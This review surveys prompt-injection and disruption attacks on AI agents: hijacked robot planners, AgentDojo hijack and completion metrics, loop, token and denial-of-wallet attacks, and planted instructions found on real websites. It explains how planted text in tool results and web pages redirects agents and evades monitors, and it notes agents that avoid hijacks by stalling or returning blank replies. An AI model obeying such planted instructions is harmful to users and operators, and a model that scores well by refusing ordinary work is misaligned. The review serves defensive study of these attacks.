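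In the audio tests, three synthetic speech messages sent DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the wrong zone in 100%, 100% and 96.7% of their 30 runs. Speech recognition badly garbled the third message but preserved its meaning. People nearby could read an altered label or hear the speech, but they might not know it wasn't a normal order.

Dorzhiev also sent the robot false range-sensor readings. In all 90 attacked runs, they made it turn away from or stop for obstacles that didn't exist. Nobody in the room would see anything unusual except the robot's movement. The attacker needs access to the robot's internal messages and, as Dorzhiev concedes, could use that access to drive the robot directly. But faking obstacles makes the robot's movements look justified in its logs.

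### A notice that affects another robot

When several robots share a planner, one robot may act on a notice that another robot read. In the main two-robot test by Nagaraja and colleagues, a notice planted in the first robot's observations led the second robot to carry out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. A notice given only to the second robot never affected the first. The planner handled both robots in a single model call and chose the first robot's action before it reached the second robot's observations.

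Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread in five further runs, although the robot that read the notice still obeyed it. With the shared call, the first robot mostly kept putting food in the fridge while the second broke things, so someone who found the notice and watched the robot nearest to it could easily conclude that the attack had failed.

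## An office-software benchmark that scores both outcomes

Most of the robot studies measured only hijacking or only disruption, so readers have to work out the other figure where they can. Software agents are easier to score because a program can compare a mailbox or bank account before and after a run. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons in a benchmark that measures both hijacking and completion rates for the same runs. Many later studies rely on this benchmark, so its definitions and mistakes affect their results.

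### Four simulated workplaces

In the Workspace environment, the agent has an email account, a calendar and a cloud drive. In Banking, it pays bills and summarises statements. In Travel, it finds and reserves things like hotels, restaurants and rental cars. In Slack, named after the workplace chat service, it reads and posts messages and opens web pages. The accounts hold invented data, which the agent reads and changes through its tools.

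Each environment has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a shorter list of attacker goals, such as sending money to an outside account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
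| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |

The benchmark has 629 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. For each pair, one short program checks whether the agent completed the task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

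The benchmark has grown since. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs. All the new pairs are in Workspace, raising its share from 38% to 59%. Overall scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because some models are much harder to hijack in Workspace. The standard attack hijacked Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, in 11.8% of Workspace pairs and 67.6% of Slack pairs, for an overall rate of 26.7%. With the original mix of environments, the same rates would average about 34%.

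### One run from start to finish

In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses this task to illustrate the attack. A run might go like this:

1. The model receives the request and a description of the banking tools.
2. It calls a tool to look up the friend's payment.
3. The tool returns the payment, but the attacker has replaced its subject line with a message that claims to come from the user. The message asks the agent to send money to an outside account first.
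4. The model chooses its next action. It can pay the attacker, refund the friend, do both or do neither.
5. When the agent has finished, one program looks for the refund and the other looks for the payment to the attacker.

In the standard attack, the attacker instructs the agent to do the attacker's task first and then continue with the original one. If the agent obeys completely, the friend gets the refund and the user may notice nothing until the next bank statement.

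### What the two rates count

Debenedetti and colleagues report the benign utility, which is the completion rate without an attack, and two rates for attacked runs. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The *utility under attack* is the share in which the agent completes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". They call its complement the untargeted attack success rate:

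untargeted attack success rate = 100% − utility under attack

Because the definition of a completed task rules out side effects, a run counts as a hijack but not as a completed task if the agent refunds the friend and also pays the attacker. Every successful hijack is therefore also an untargeted success, so the hijacking rate can't exceed the disruption rate, even when the user's and attacker's goals are compatible.

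Some later papers count task completion alone. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, define utility under attack as the share of user tasks solved while an injection is present. Peng and colleagues use a similar definition and note that their measures are "not mutually exclusive". In their Slack tests, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 72.4% of pairs and the attacker's in 67.6%. These add up to 140%, so some runs must have satisfied both:

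share of runs satisfying both ≥ 72.4% + 67.6% − 100% = 40%

The attack disrupted 27.6% of these runs if we count only whether the user's task was completed, and at least 67.6% under the original definition. So in at least 42 of the 105 Slack runs, someone who checked only the user's task would have found nothing wrong. Peng and colleagues' set-up repeats the user's request during the run, which probably helps the model return to it after a hijack.

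### The 2024 results

The models in the first tests are long out of date. The table gives six of the ten.

| Model | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, attacked | Untargeted rate | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 25.6% |
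| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 81.7% | 20.0% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 74.9% | 1.0% |

The untargeted rate is misleading on its own. Command-R+ has a much higher rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it failed nearly as often with no attacker present. The attack raised its failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 27 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest increase of any model tested.

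More capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's goal even when they try to follow it. Success also depended on the goal. One Travel goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. No run against GPT-4o achieved both, although the agent often did one of them. The benchmark scores these partial hijacks as failures, even if the agent sent the personal details.

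GPT-4o's results suggest that the scoring may be looser than the stated definition. The attack failed to hijack GPT-4o in 52.3% of pairs, and GPT-4o completed the user's task in 50.1%. If the checks had excluded every hijacked run, it would have completed the user's task in about 96% of the runs that weren't hijacked, compared with 69% when nobody was attacking it. That could happen only if the hijacks fell mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway. More likely, the checks passed some runs in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

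(The *AgentDojo* paper also gives 57.7% for GPT-4o's hijacking rate in one table, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues list the same figure. It looks like a misprint. The paper describes a combined attack, which takes the best of four messages for each pair, as about 10 points stronger, yet that attack scores only 57.55%.)

### When the attacker wasn't trying to disrupt anything

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried three cruder messages on GPT-4o. These hijacked it in only 4–6% of pairs, and their untargeted rates were 31–33%. GPT-4o fails 31% of the time without an attack, so the messages raised its failure rate by at most about two percentage points.

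Even with the background subtracted, the figure measures how often the user's task suffers during an attack that has a different goal and whose message tells the agent to finish the user's task. Nobody attempted a disruption attack, but a disruptor could send the same message, so the figure is a fair estimate of the least that a disruptor could achieve. A message written to cause failure might disrupt the task much more often.

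An appendix to *AgentDojo* tests five messages of that kind. One tells the agent to stop, and another consists of swearing. Two others give it an unwelcome job, solving a CAPTCHA or writing someone an offensive email. The last warns the agent that what it has just read is illegal. None was clearly better than the standard hijacking attack at making the agent fail its task, and some were worse.

This is weak evidence that hijacking is the better way to disrupt an agent. The stated definition counts every successful hijack in the attack's favor, even when the user's task went perfectly. The researchers also chose the hijacking attack's wording because it worked well in early tests, but they don't report a similar search for the best way to make an agent stop. The comparison of attacks on household planners had the same weakness. The robot experiments with false safety alerts suggest that wording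 matters for stopping an agent too, since some alerts worked far better than others.

### Tasks that no agent could finish

Some of the failures result from flaws in the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found tasks in which the injection overwrites information that the agent needs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted message replaces the items and the amounts due, so even an agent that ignores the message can't pay it. The refund task may have a milder version of this problem, because the planted message replaces the subject line that could show which payment was for dinner.

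An attacker who can edit a bill can do this in real life, but it disrupts the document, and a person reading the bill would be just as stuck. Counting it against the agent makes every model look more fragile and hides differences between models, since none of them can pass.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also object to some of the completion checks. In a Slack task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article. The check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the summary and then a second message fails.

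They moved the injections, rewrote the checks and tested GPT-4o again with no defence. Its utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, so nearly 30% of the apparent disruption disappeared. They treat that whole difference as error, which seems too generous to the agent. If an attacker caused the second message, the run should fail under the original definition. Part of the gain therefore comes from repairing impossible tasks and part from changing what counts as completion, and the published figures don't separate the two.

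The completion rate can also shift for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming tools barely changed AgentDojo's hijacking rate, but benign utility fell by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the renamed tool and rose by 5.2 points on tasks that didn't. The paper calls the effect suggestive and not established. If it is real, tool naming could account for an apparent disruption effect of a few points.

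### How 2026 models fare

The original attack no longer works well against strong models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* tried it on ten tasks, four times each, and none of the models tested followed its instructions, though the agents were also following the researchers' own safety rules. Every model acted most often on another planted text, which relied on apparent authority.

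In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on ten models, using 130 pairs and seven fixed messages. They counted a pair as hijacked if any of the seven messages worked. (This Zhang helped create AgentDojo and is not the author of the robot studies above.) For six of the models, they also collected stronger attacks on banking tasks from two automated search methods and seven experts who spent 144 hours looking for weaknesses. The last column shows how often at least one of these stronger attacks succeeded.

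| Model | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, fixed messages | Hijacked, fixed messages | Hijacked, stronger attacks (banking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% | 70.5% | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.5% | 71.4% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.8% | 84.7% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 77.7% | 83.1% | Not tested |
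| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 100% |

The fixed messages never made Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the attacker's goal, but they still disrupted the user's work, lowering the model's completion rate by about 8 points. In contrast, at least one message hijacked Kimi-K2.6 in half the pairs, but its completion rate hardly changed.

Overwritten information could explain some of the lost completions. Zhang and colleagues found another cause in Gemini 3.1 Pro's transcripts. The model's failures were concentrated on two messages that dictated the format of its reply, which could lead it to return nothing or only a fragment.

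The link between capability and vulnerability seen in 2024 also no longer holds. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted attacks best, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed every task when not under attack, was among the easiest to hijack.

A low score against fixed messages doesn't show that an agent is safe, as Claude Haiku 4.5's jump from 1.5% to 97.6% shows. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, found a smaller effect on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no defence, the original attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With a detector, it never succeeded, but the generated attacks did in 8.2% of cases. *AutoDojo* also found that vague requests are riskier. In Banking, its attacks hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66.7% of cases where the user left the most to the agent's judgement, and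 in 13.9% where the user specified everything.

The laboratories mostly use their own or commercial tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. The 96.23% figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic notes that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in actual use. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

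Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

A single attack success rate can hide large differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would have succeeded in virtually every scenario by then, so some scenarios must be far harder to attack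 than others.

Zhang et al. and Peng et al. both report how often agents complete their tasks under attack and how often attacks hijack the agents, although Zhang et al. report only hijacking rates for their stronger attacks. The laboratories' headline figures cover only resistance to hijacking. OpenAI says its training is meant to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but a resistance rate doesn't measure that ability.

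### A perfect score from doing nothing

An agent can have a low hijacking rate because it rarely acts. When Zhang and colleagues first tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, its hijacking rate was zero. They then read some of the transcripts and found that the model had often put off financial actions when the request left out details. For the results in the table, they added an instruction telling the model that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

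With that instruction, the fixed messages still hijacked only 1.5% of pairs, so caution had probably not prevented many hijacks of that kind. The paper doesn't specify which attacks the original zero covers or how many user tasks the model completed under the default instructions. Without this information, we can't tell how much of the zero came from the model recognising attacks and how much from it never reaching the payment.

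An agent may have good reason to put off a payment. Under AgentDojo's original instructions, the agent must not make assumptions about the values it enters, but no user is there to answer its questions. In an office, the user could confirm the amount in a few seconds. The benchmark records the same failure whether the agent asks a sensible question or gives up. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* counts stopping to ask as not carrying out the planted request, which is reasonable for a hijacking rate but doesn't show whether the user's work got done.

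In a more extreme case, a test by the vendor Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 usually explained what it had refused and why. The comparison comes from a company's marketing site, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. If the comparison is right, the two models would be very different to use despite their similar scores.

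An average across environments can also hide a drop in completed tasks in one of them. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to ignore planted instructions. Across all four environments, its hijacking rate fell and its completion rate under attack rose from 74.0% to 79.8%. In Slack, the hijacking rate fell from 67.6% to 24.8%, but completion under attack also fell, from 72.4% to 50.5%. Without an attack, completion in Slack fell only from 95.2% to 90.5%.

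Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that every benchmark publish benign utility, utility under attack and the hijacking rate. Reporting all three would reveal an agent that scores well by doing nothing. The three numbers still wouldn't distinguish an agent that asks a question from one that returns a blank reply, so benchmarks should count those outcomes separately.

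## Loops, wasted actions and runaway costs in tool-using agents

An agent that returns a blank reply costs little, but when an agent repeats a step or does work nobody asked for, someone pays for every call to the model. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, tried to cause such failures without asking for anything plainly harmful. Agents at the time often got stuck on their own, and the researchers called their attack "malfunction amplification" because it was meant to make this happen more often.

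### Repetition and irrelevant actions

The study's first attack makes the agent repeat a step until it reaches its software's step limit. The second makes it do something harmless but irrelevant, such as emailing someone unconnected to the task. One such email does little damage, but an agent that sends one after every request produces spam.

The attacker chooses the irrelevant action in advance, but Zhang, Tan and colleagues measured only whether the agent failed the user's task. The figures below are therefore all disruption rates.

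| Agent and point of entry | Failures, no attack | Failures, repetition | Failures, irrelevant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 simulated cases, user's request | 15.3% | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Email agent, user's request | 0% | 90% | 75% |
| Spreadsheet agent, user's request | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| Email agent, incoming email | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Spreadsheet agent, data file | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest rates come from adding a sentence to the user's request, which an outsider can rarely do. Repetition worked much less often when the planted text arrived in an email, and the spreadsheet agent ignored everything planted in its files. The agents themselves judged whether they had completed each task, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

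The simulated agents in the table ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Claude 2, the repetition attack made 88.1% of tasks fail, and with GPT-4 it made 32.1% fail. Garbling or paraphrasing the request had much less effect, and the largest increase in the failure rate was from 10.5% to 20.0%, with Claude 2.

To test whether the failures could spread, the researchers gave the attacker control of one agent, which then sent messages to a second. When both agents handled email, the second failed in 30% of cases under the repetition attack and 50% under the irrelevant-action attack. When a spreadsheet agent passed its results to an email agent, the rates were 80% and 75%. An agent that resists planted text can therefore still pass it to one that doesn't. These tests covered a single handover, so they don't show that the failures would spread through a larger network.

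### Asking the model to spot the attack

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also had the agent's own model inspect each request before acting on it. They first asked the model whether the request could be harmful or break the usage policy. Because that question favours detecting openly harmful requests, they then asked whether the request was a deliberate attempt to cause a malfunction. For comparison, they used attacks from earlier research that tried to steal data or do direct harm. The table shows how often the model flagged the complete request, including the planted part.

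| Planted request | Flagged as harmful | Flagged as causing a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 100% | 69.3% |
| Do direct harm | 83.7% | 42.7% |
| Repeat a step | 0% | 20.0% |
| Take an irrelevant action | 0% | 0% |

The harmless-looking requests were clearly harder to catch, even when the question was written with them in mind. This is unsurprising for the irrelevant actions, since a user might well want an email sent to that address, and the words alone don't show who asked for it. Checking where the instruction came from could work better, but the study didn't test this.

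The result applies only to reading the request. A monitor that watches the agent and counts repeated actions could catch a simple loop, as it could with the robots' acknowledgement loops.

### Loops in newer agents

All three models in *Breaking Agents* are long out of date, so its failure rates are of historical interest. Newer studies measure the problem differently. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Xu who studied patches on robot arms) tried to convince agents that their tasks weren't finished. They planted text in material the agent would read, but could not see the agent's internals or change the text during the run. They tested eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on 60 tasks.

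Fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. Texts tailored to each model's habits raised the average factor to 3.57, so a ten-step task would take about 36 steps, and the worst case was a factor of 25. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, were less affected than open-ended ones. *AutoDojo* found something similar for hijacking, where vague requests were the riskiest.

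Xu and colleagues used simulated tools and measured extra steps rather than correct answers. They found that newer agents can still be kept working too long, but did not measure how often this makes the user's task fail.

Agents can also keep running needlessly without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents with access to email, chat and files, found that they fell into conversations that used up resources. They also responded to ordinary requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential endless loops. In one project, the program keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one it can read, with no limit on attempts. An attacker who can make the model's replies unreadable could keep this loop running without persuading the agent of anything.

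### Finished tasks with enormous bills

A loop that prevents the agent from finishing shows up as a failed task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed an attack in which the agent finishes the task but does far more work than it needs to. The attacker runs a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server returns the correct result only after drawing the agent into a series of long, unnecessary calls.

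The table gives results for four of the six models on ToolBench, one of two sets of tool-using tasks. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Tasks completed, normal | Tasks completed and attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
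| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The largest increase was 658×, for Mistral Large on the other set of tasks, where a normal run used only 87 tokens. These multiples depend heavily on the length of the normal run. Seed, for example, produced the most tokens under attack but has the smallest multiple in the table.

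Across all six models and both sets of tasks, the last column was 2 to 19 percentage points below normal completion. The real loss may be smaller, because that column leaves out runs where the agent completed the task without falling for the attack.

The extra work also affected other users, slowing an unrelated job on the same machines to about half its normal speed. This made the attack a denial of service in the ordinary sense, even though the attacked agent usually completed its task. Llama's energy use on ToolBench rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours.

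Zhou and colleagues tested several ways to detect the attack. A filter for unusual-looking text didn't help, because the planted text looked no stranger than ordinary tool descriptions. The model's self-monitoring and two safety models that read the whole run each flagged less than 3% of attacks. The safety models check for unsafe content, which these attacks didn't contain.

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attack can delay an agent. The attack leads the agent to a web page with a hard reasoning problem, which the agent tries to solve before returning to its task. When the attacker had white-box access to the model, a shopping agent running on Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds instead of 30, while its accuracy stayed at about 95%. Without such access, the attack got older models to open the page in only 39–58% of cases.

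Li and colleagues count an early failure as a success for the defence, because an agent that stops early runs up no further costs. The attacker therefore wants the user's task to go well enough to keep the agent running.

### Paying for the same text repeatedly

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied a related attack called "denial of wallet", which aims to run up the victim's bill. The attacker controls what is returned by a tool that the operator has already approved. Many agents keep each tool result in the text they send to the model, so the provider charges for it again on every later call.

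If the starting prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the agent calls the model N times, then

total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens and twenty calls use 210,000, nearly four times as many. Ordinary long tasks have the same problem, but an attacker can make it worse by returning longer results and encouraging more calls.

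A small experiment with GPT-5.5 shows the effect. The researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first result in a document search and nothing to later ones. In one session, the next three calls used 404, 407 and 404 more input tokens than in a normal session. The agent completed the search in all eight sessions, with or without padding.

In the main test of 243 runs on six model families, the total input of one session reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. This figure is not comparable with the 658× above because it measures a session against its own first call, so even a normal ten-call session would score at least 10. Dollar costs are easier to interpret. Nine normal sessions cost an average of $0.014, while 69 attacked sessions cost an average of $0.820, with a maximum of $3.404.

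However, the normal sessions used a different task, so the gap is hard to attribute to the attack alone. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared normal and attacked sessions of four turns each, three versions of the attack cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as normal. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from making sessions longer.

### What the usual scores miss

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sessions a day and a compromised tool affects 50 of them. Using the average costs above:

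normal bill: 1,000 × $0.014 = $14.00

attacked bill: 950 × $0.014 + 50 × $0.820 = $54.30

The bill nearly quadruples, and 5% of the sessions account for about three-quarters of it.

Suppose the agent's completion rate in those 50 sessions falls as much as Llama's did in the ToolBench test, from 98.1% to 96.2%. That adds about one failed task a day and raises the overall failure rate from 1.9% to 2.0%. The hijacking rate stays at zero if the evaluator is looking for stolen data or unauthorised payments, because the agent called only a tool that the task required.

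A completion test with a spending limit would catch these sessions, but AgentDojo's utility under attack has no such limit.

### Filling the memory and the disk

A user can also exhaust the resources of the computer that the agent runs on. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a testing tool that reads an agent's code to find where it stores data, then writes ordinary-looking requests that make the agent store too much. The tool was tested on 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen have since received official vulnerability numbers.

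The attacker here is someone who can send the agent requests, for example through a public web page. The requests need no hidden instructions, since many of these agents are meant to download and summarise files. Luo and colleagues made it easier to exhaust each agent's resources by giving it only the minimum hardware it required, often 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. But the flaws they found were failures to limit or delete data, so a larger disk would also fill up, just more slowly.

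One agent stopped downloads after 30 seconds, which capped each file at roughly 300 MB, and limited the number of turns in a session. But it never deleted the files, so about 34 downloads of that size over several sessions would fill a 10 GB disk.

This kind of attack can also hide its source. An attacker can fill most of the space and leave, so that the next ordinary user triggers the crash. That user then appears to the system's maintainer to have caused it.

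### What a limit does to the task

Limits on an agent's steps, time and spending prevent unlimited losses. AutoGPT, one of the agents that Luo and colleagues tested, now allows 100 MB per download and 1 GB per run, and deletes the files afterwards. Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls and spending. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. Replays can't show how an attacker would adapt to a defence, so they also built seven attacks designed with the limits in mind. None cost more than $0.105 before a limit stopped it.

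Li (2026) argues in *ThinkTrap* that limiting the number of requests is not enough, because one request can cause a huge amount of work. *ThinkTrap* reports cutting a model service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal with fewer than ten requests a minute.

An attacker can also stay below the limit. In the denial-of-wallet tests, 18 of the 69 attacked sessions never exceeded the $0.10 spending limit. In one version of the attack, the median session cost $0.083, about six times the normal median. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the damage from their attack but did not reliably stop the attack.

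When a limit stops the agent, the user's task usually fails. The repetition attacks in *Breaking Agents* ended at a step limit, and the researchers counted those runs as successful attacks. A limit therefore protects the operator from an attacker who wants to run up a large bill, but it helps an attacker who wants the task to fail.

Limits can also stop legitimate work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that a limit of five consecutive tool-using turns interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. Applying this limit only when the prompt was growing suspiciously avoided those interruptions and still stopped the 41 recorded attacks, but the spending limit interrupted seven of the workflows.

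In another test, a fixed limit of $0.10 let the agent complete 13 of 24 workflows and interrupted nine. Each interrupted workflow had passed nine of its ten checkpoints, so the operator had paid for nearly all the work without getting a finished result. A second policy released up to $0.16 as separate software verified that the agent had passed checkpoints, and the agent completed 22 of the 24 workflows. The larger budget alone may explain the improvement, because the test didn't include a fixed limit of $0.16.

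Shortening the history is a less disruptive way to save money. Keeping every tool result in full cost 21–36% more than deleting or summarising earlier results. With deletion, only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results succeeded on each of two model services. With short summaries written by ordinary software, 10 of 12 succeeded on one service and 11 of 12 on the other. Summaries don't limit how many calls the agent makes, so they can't replace a spending limit.

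It is not always clear who should set these limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. But these projects supply or connect tools, and the application running the agent decides what to send back to the model, as the maintainers of MCP's Python software said when they closed the researchers' report. The survey therefore doesn't show how many agent applications lack a spending limit.

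Li and colleagues mention a softer limit, at which the agent asks for confirmation before continuing. This could save a legitimate task that is nearly finished. But someone must be available to answer, and an attacker who can trigger the question often enough will waste that person's time instead of the operator's money.

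## Attacks found on real websites and in deployed products

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far on their own test systems. Surveys of public websites have found text that other people planted for agents to read. Most of it is meant to disrupt the agent's work, but the real cases with the most serious potential consequences are hijacks.

### A census of planted instructions

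Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its instructions. They also searched for such phrases on Censys and Shodan, services that scan the internet for servers.

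The searches produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches, checked them by hand, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They accepted every match in a page's headers, the technical data that a server sends with the page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

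Planted instructions of this kind are rare. Common Crawl contained 9,676 affected pages, or about one in 124,000.

The table shows what the injections were for. One injection can have several labels, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of injections | Hosts | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption or degradation | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 | 91% |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 | 88% |
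| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 | 12% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 | 6% |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 | 7% |
| Data theft | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% |

Disruptive prompts outnumber attempts at data theft by nearly 700 to 1. Most of them (8,469) are instructions to produce junk, such as random numbers or endless repetition. One is an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 157 are attempts to make the agent run a command, such as one that deletes files or a database. The reputation prompts are mostly product promotion, instructions to cite the page, or requests for a good review, and 48 of them praise a job candidate.

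### Why injections and hosts give different pictures

A site owner who adds one line to a template can put the same prompt on thousands of pages. For example, a prompt asking for a story accounts for 1,463 injections, almost a tenth of the total, but appears on only two hosts. Counting injections gives those two hosts almost as much weight as all 139 hosts with reputation prompts combined.

Counting hosts can mislead too. A prompt asking the model to return a fixed piece of text forever appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the census. Khodayari and colleagues also found 1,022 injections in a non-standard header called X-LLM, on 1,017 hosts. The counts are so close that these are probably the same injections. A single operator or piece of software may have produced them all, in which case half the hosts are not independent cases.

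The researchers found 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts only through Censys and Shodan, where they had searched for injections. Those hosts show what kinds of prompt exist, but only the 285 hosts from Common Crawl can be used to estimate how common the practice is.

When a site owner puts the same prompt on every page, the number of hosts is the better guide to how many people chose to use it. But on a jobs site, hundreds of employers may each plant a prompt in their own advert, and counting the site as one host would miss how many there are. Neither count directly measures an agent's chance of encountering a prompt, because that depends on which pages the agent reads.

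### Site owners as attackers

On the web, the person planting the instructions usually owns the page, unlike in the office example, where the attacker was an outsider. Of the injections, 78.4% were in site operators' own content, 20.1% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.4% were in comments and other posts by users.

Many website owners want to keep AI companies from copying their work. Owners usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated visitors may fetch, but some AI agents ignore it. Owners can therefore address the model directly, with an injection that forbids it to train on the text or reuse personal details. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,141 injections meant to protect personal information, on 1,501 hosts, and 2,051 asserting copyright, on 357 hosts.

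Other website owners want to know when a visitor is an AI. A job advert, for example, may contain a hidden request that any AI writing an application include a telltale phrase. There were 2,499 prompts of this kind. Another 598 were honeypots, meant to get an agent to do something that reveals it is an AI. One instructs the agent to open a particular page and send its model name and the answer to a sum.

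If the applicant's agent includes the telltale phrase and sends the application, it has been hijacked but has still completed the user's task. The employer may then discard the application, but that decision about the applicant doesn't count as a failure by the agent.

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the same sites often do both. The two categories cover 1,864 and 1,795 hosts, out of 2,042 in total, so the number of hosts with both must be at least:

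1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617

That is 79% of the hosts, so much of the "offensive" junk probably comes from people trying to make their pages useless to scrapers. One prompt in the data-protection category contains a request for random numbers, followed by a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

Some websites try to defend themselves against AI visitors with methods that can do harm. In its own search of Common Crawl, Google found a page that tries to lure AI visitors to a second page, where the text never stops loading. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a harsher example. The page tries to stop scraping by getting the agent to delete the files on its computer and run a command that exhausts the machine's resources. An ordinary user whose assistant opened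 that page could lose everything on the machine.

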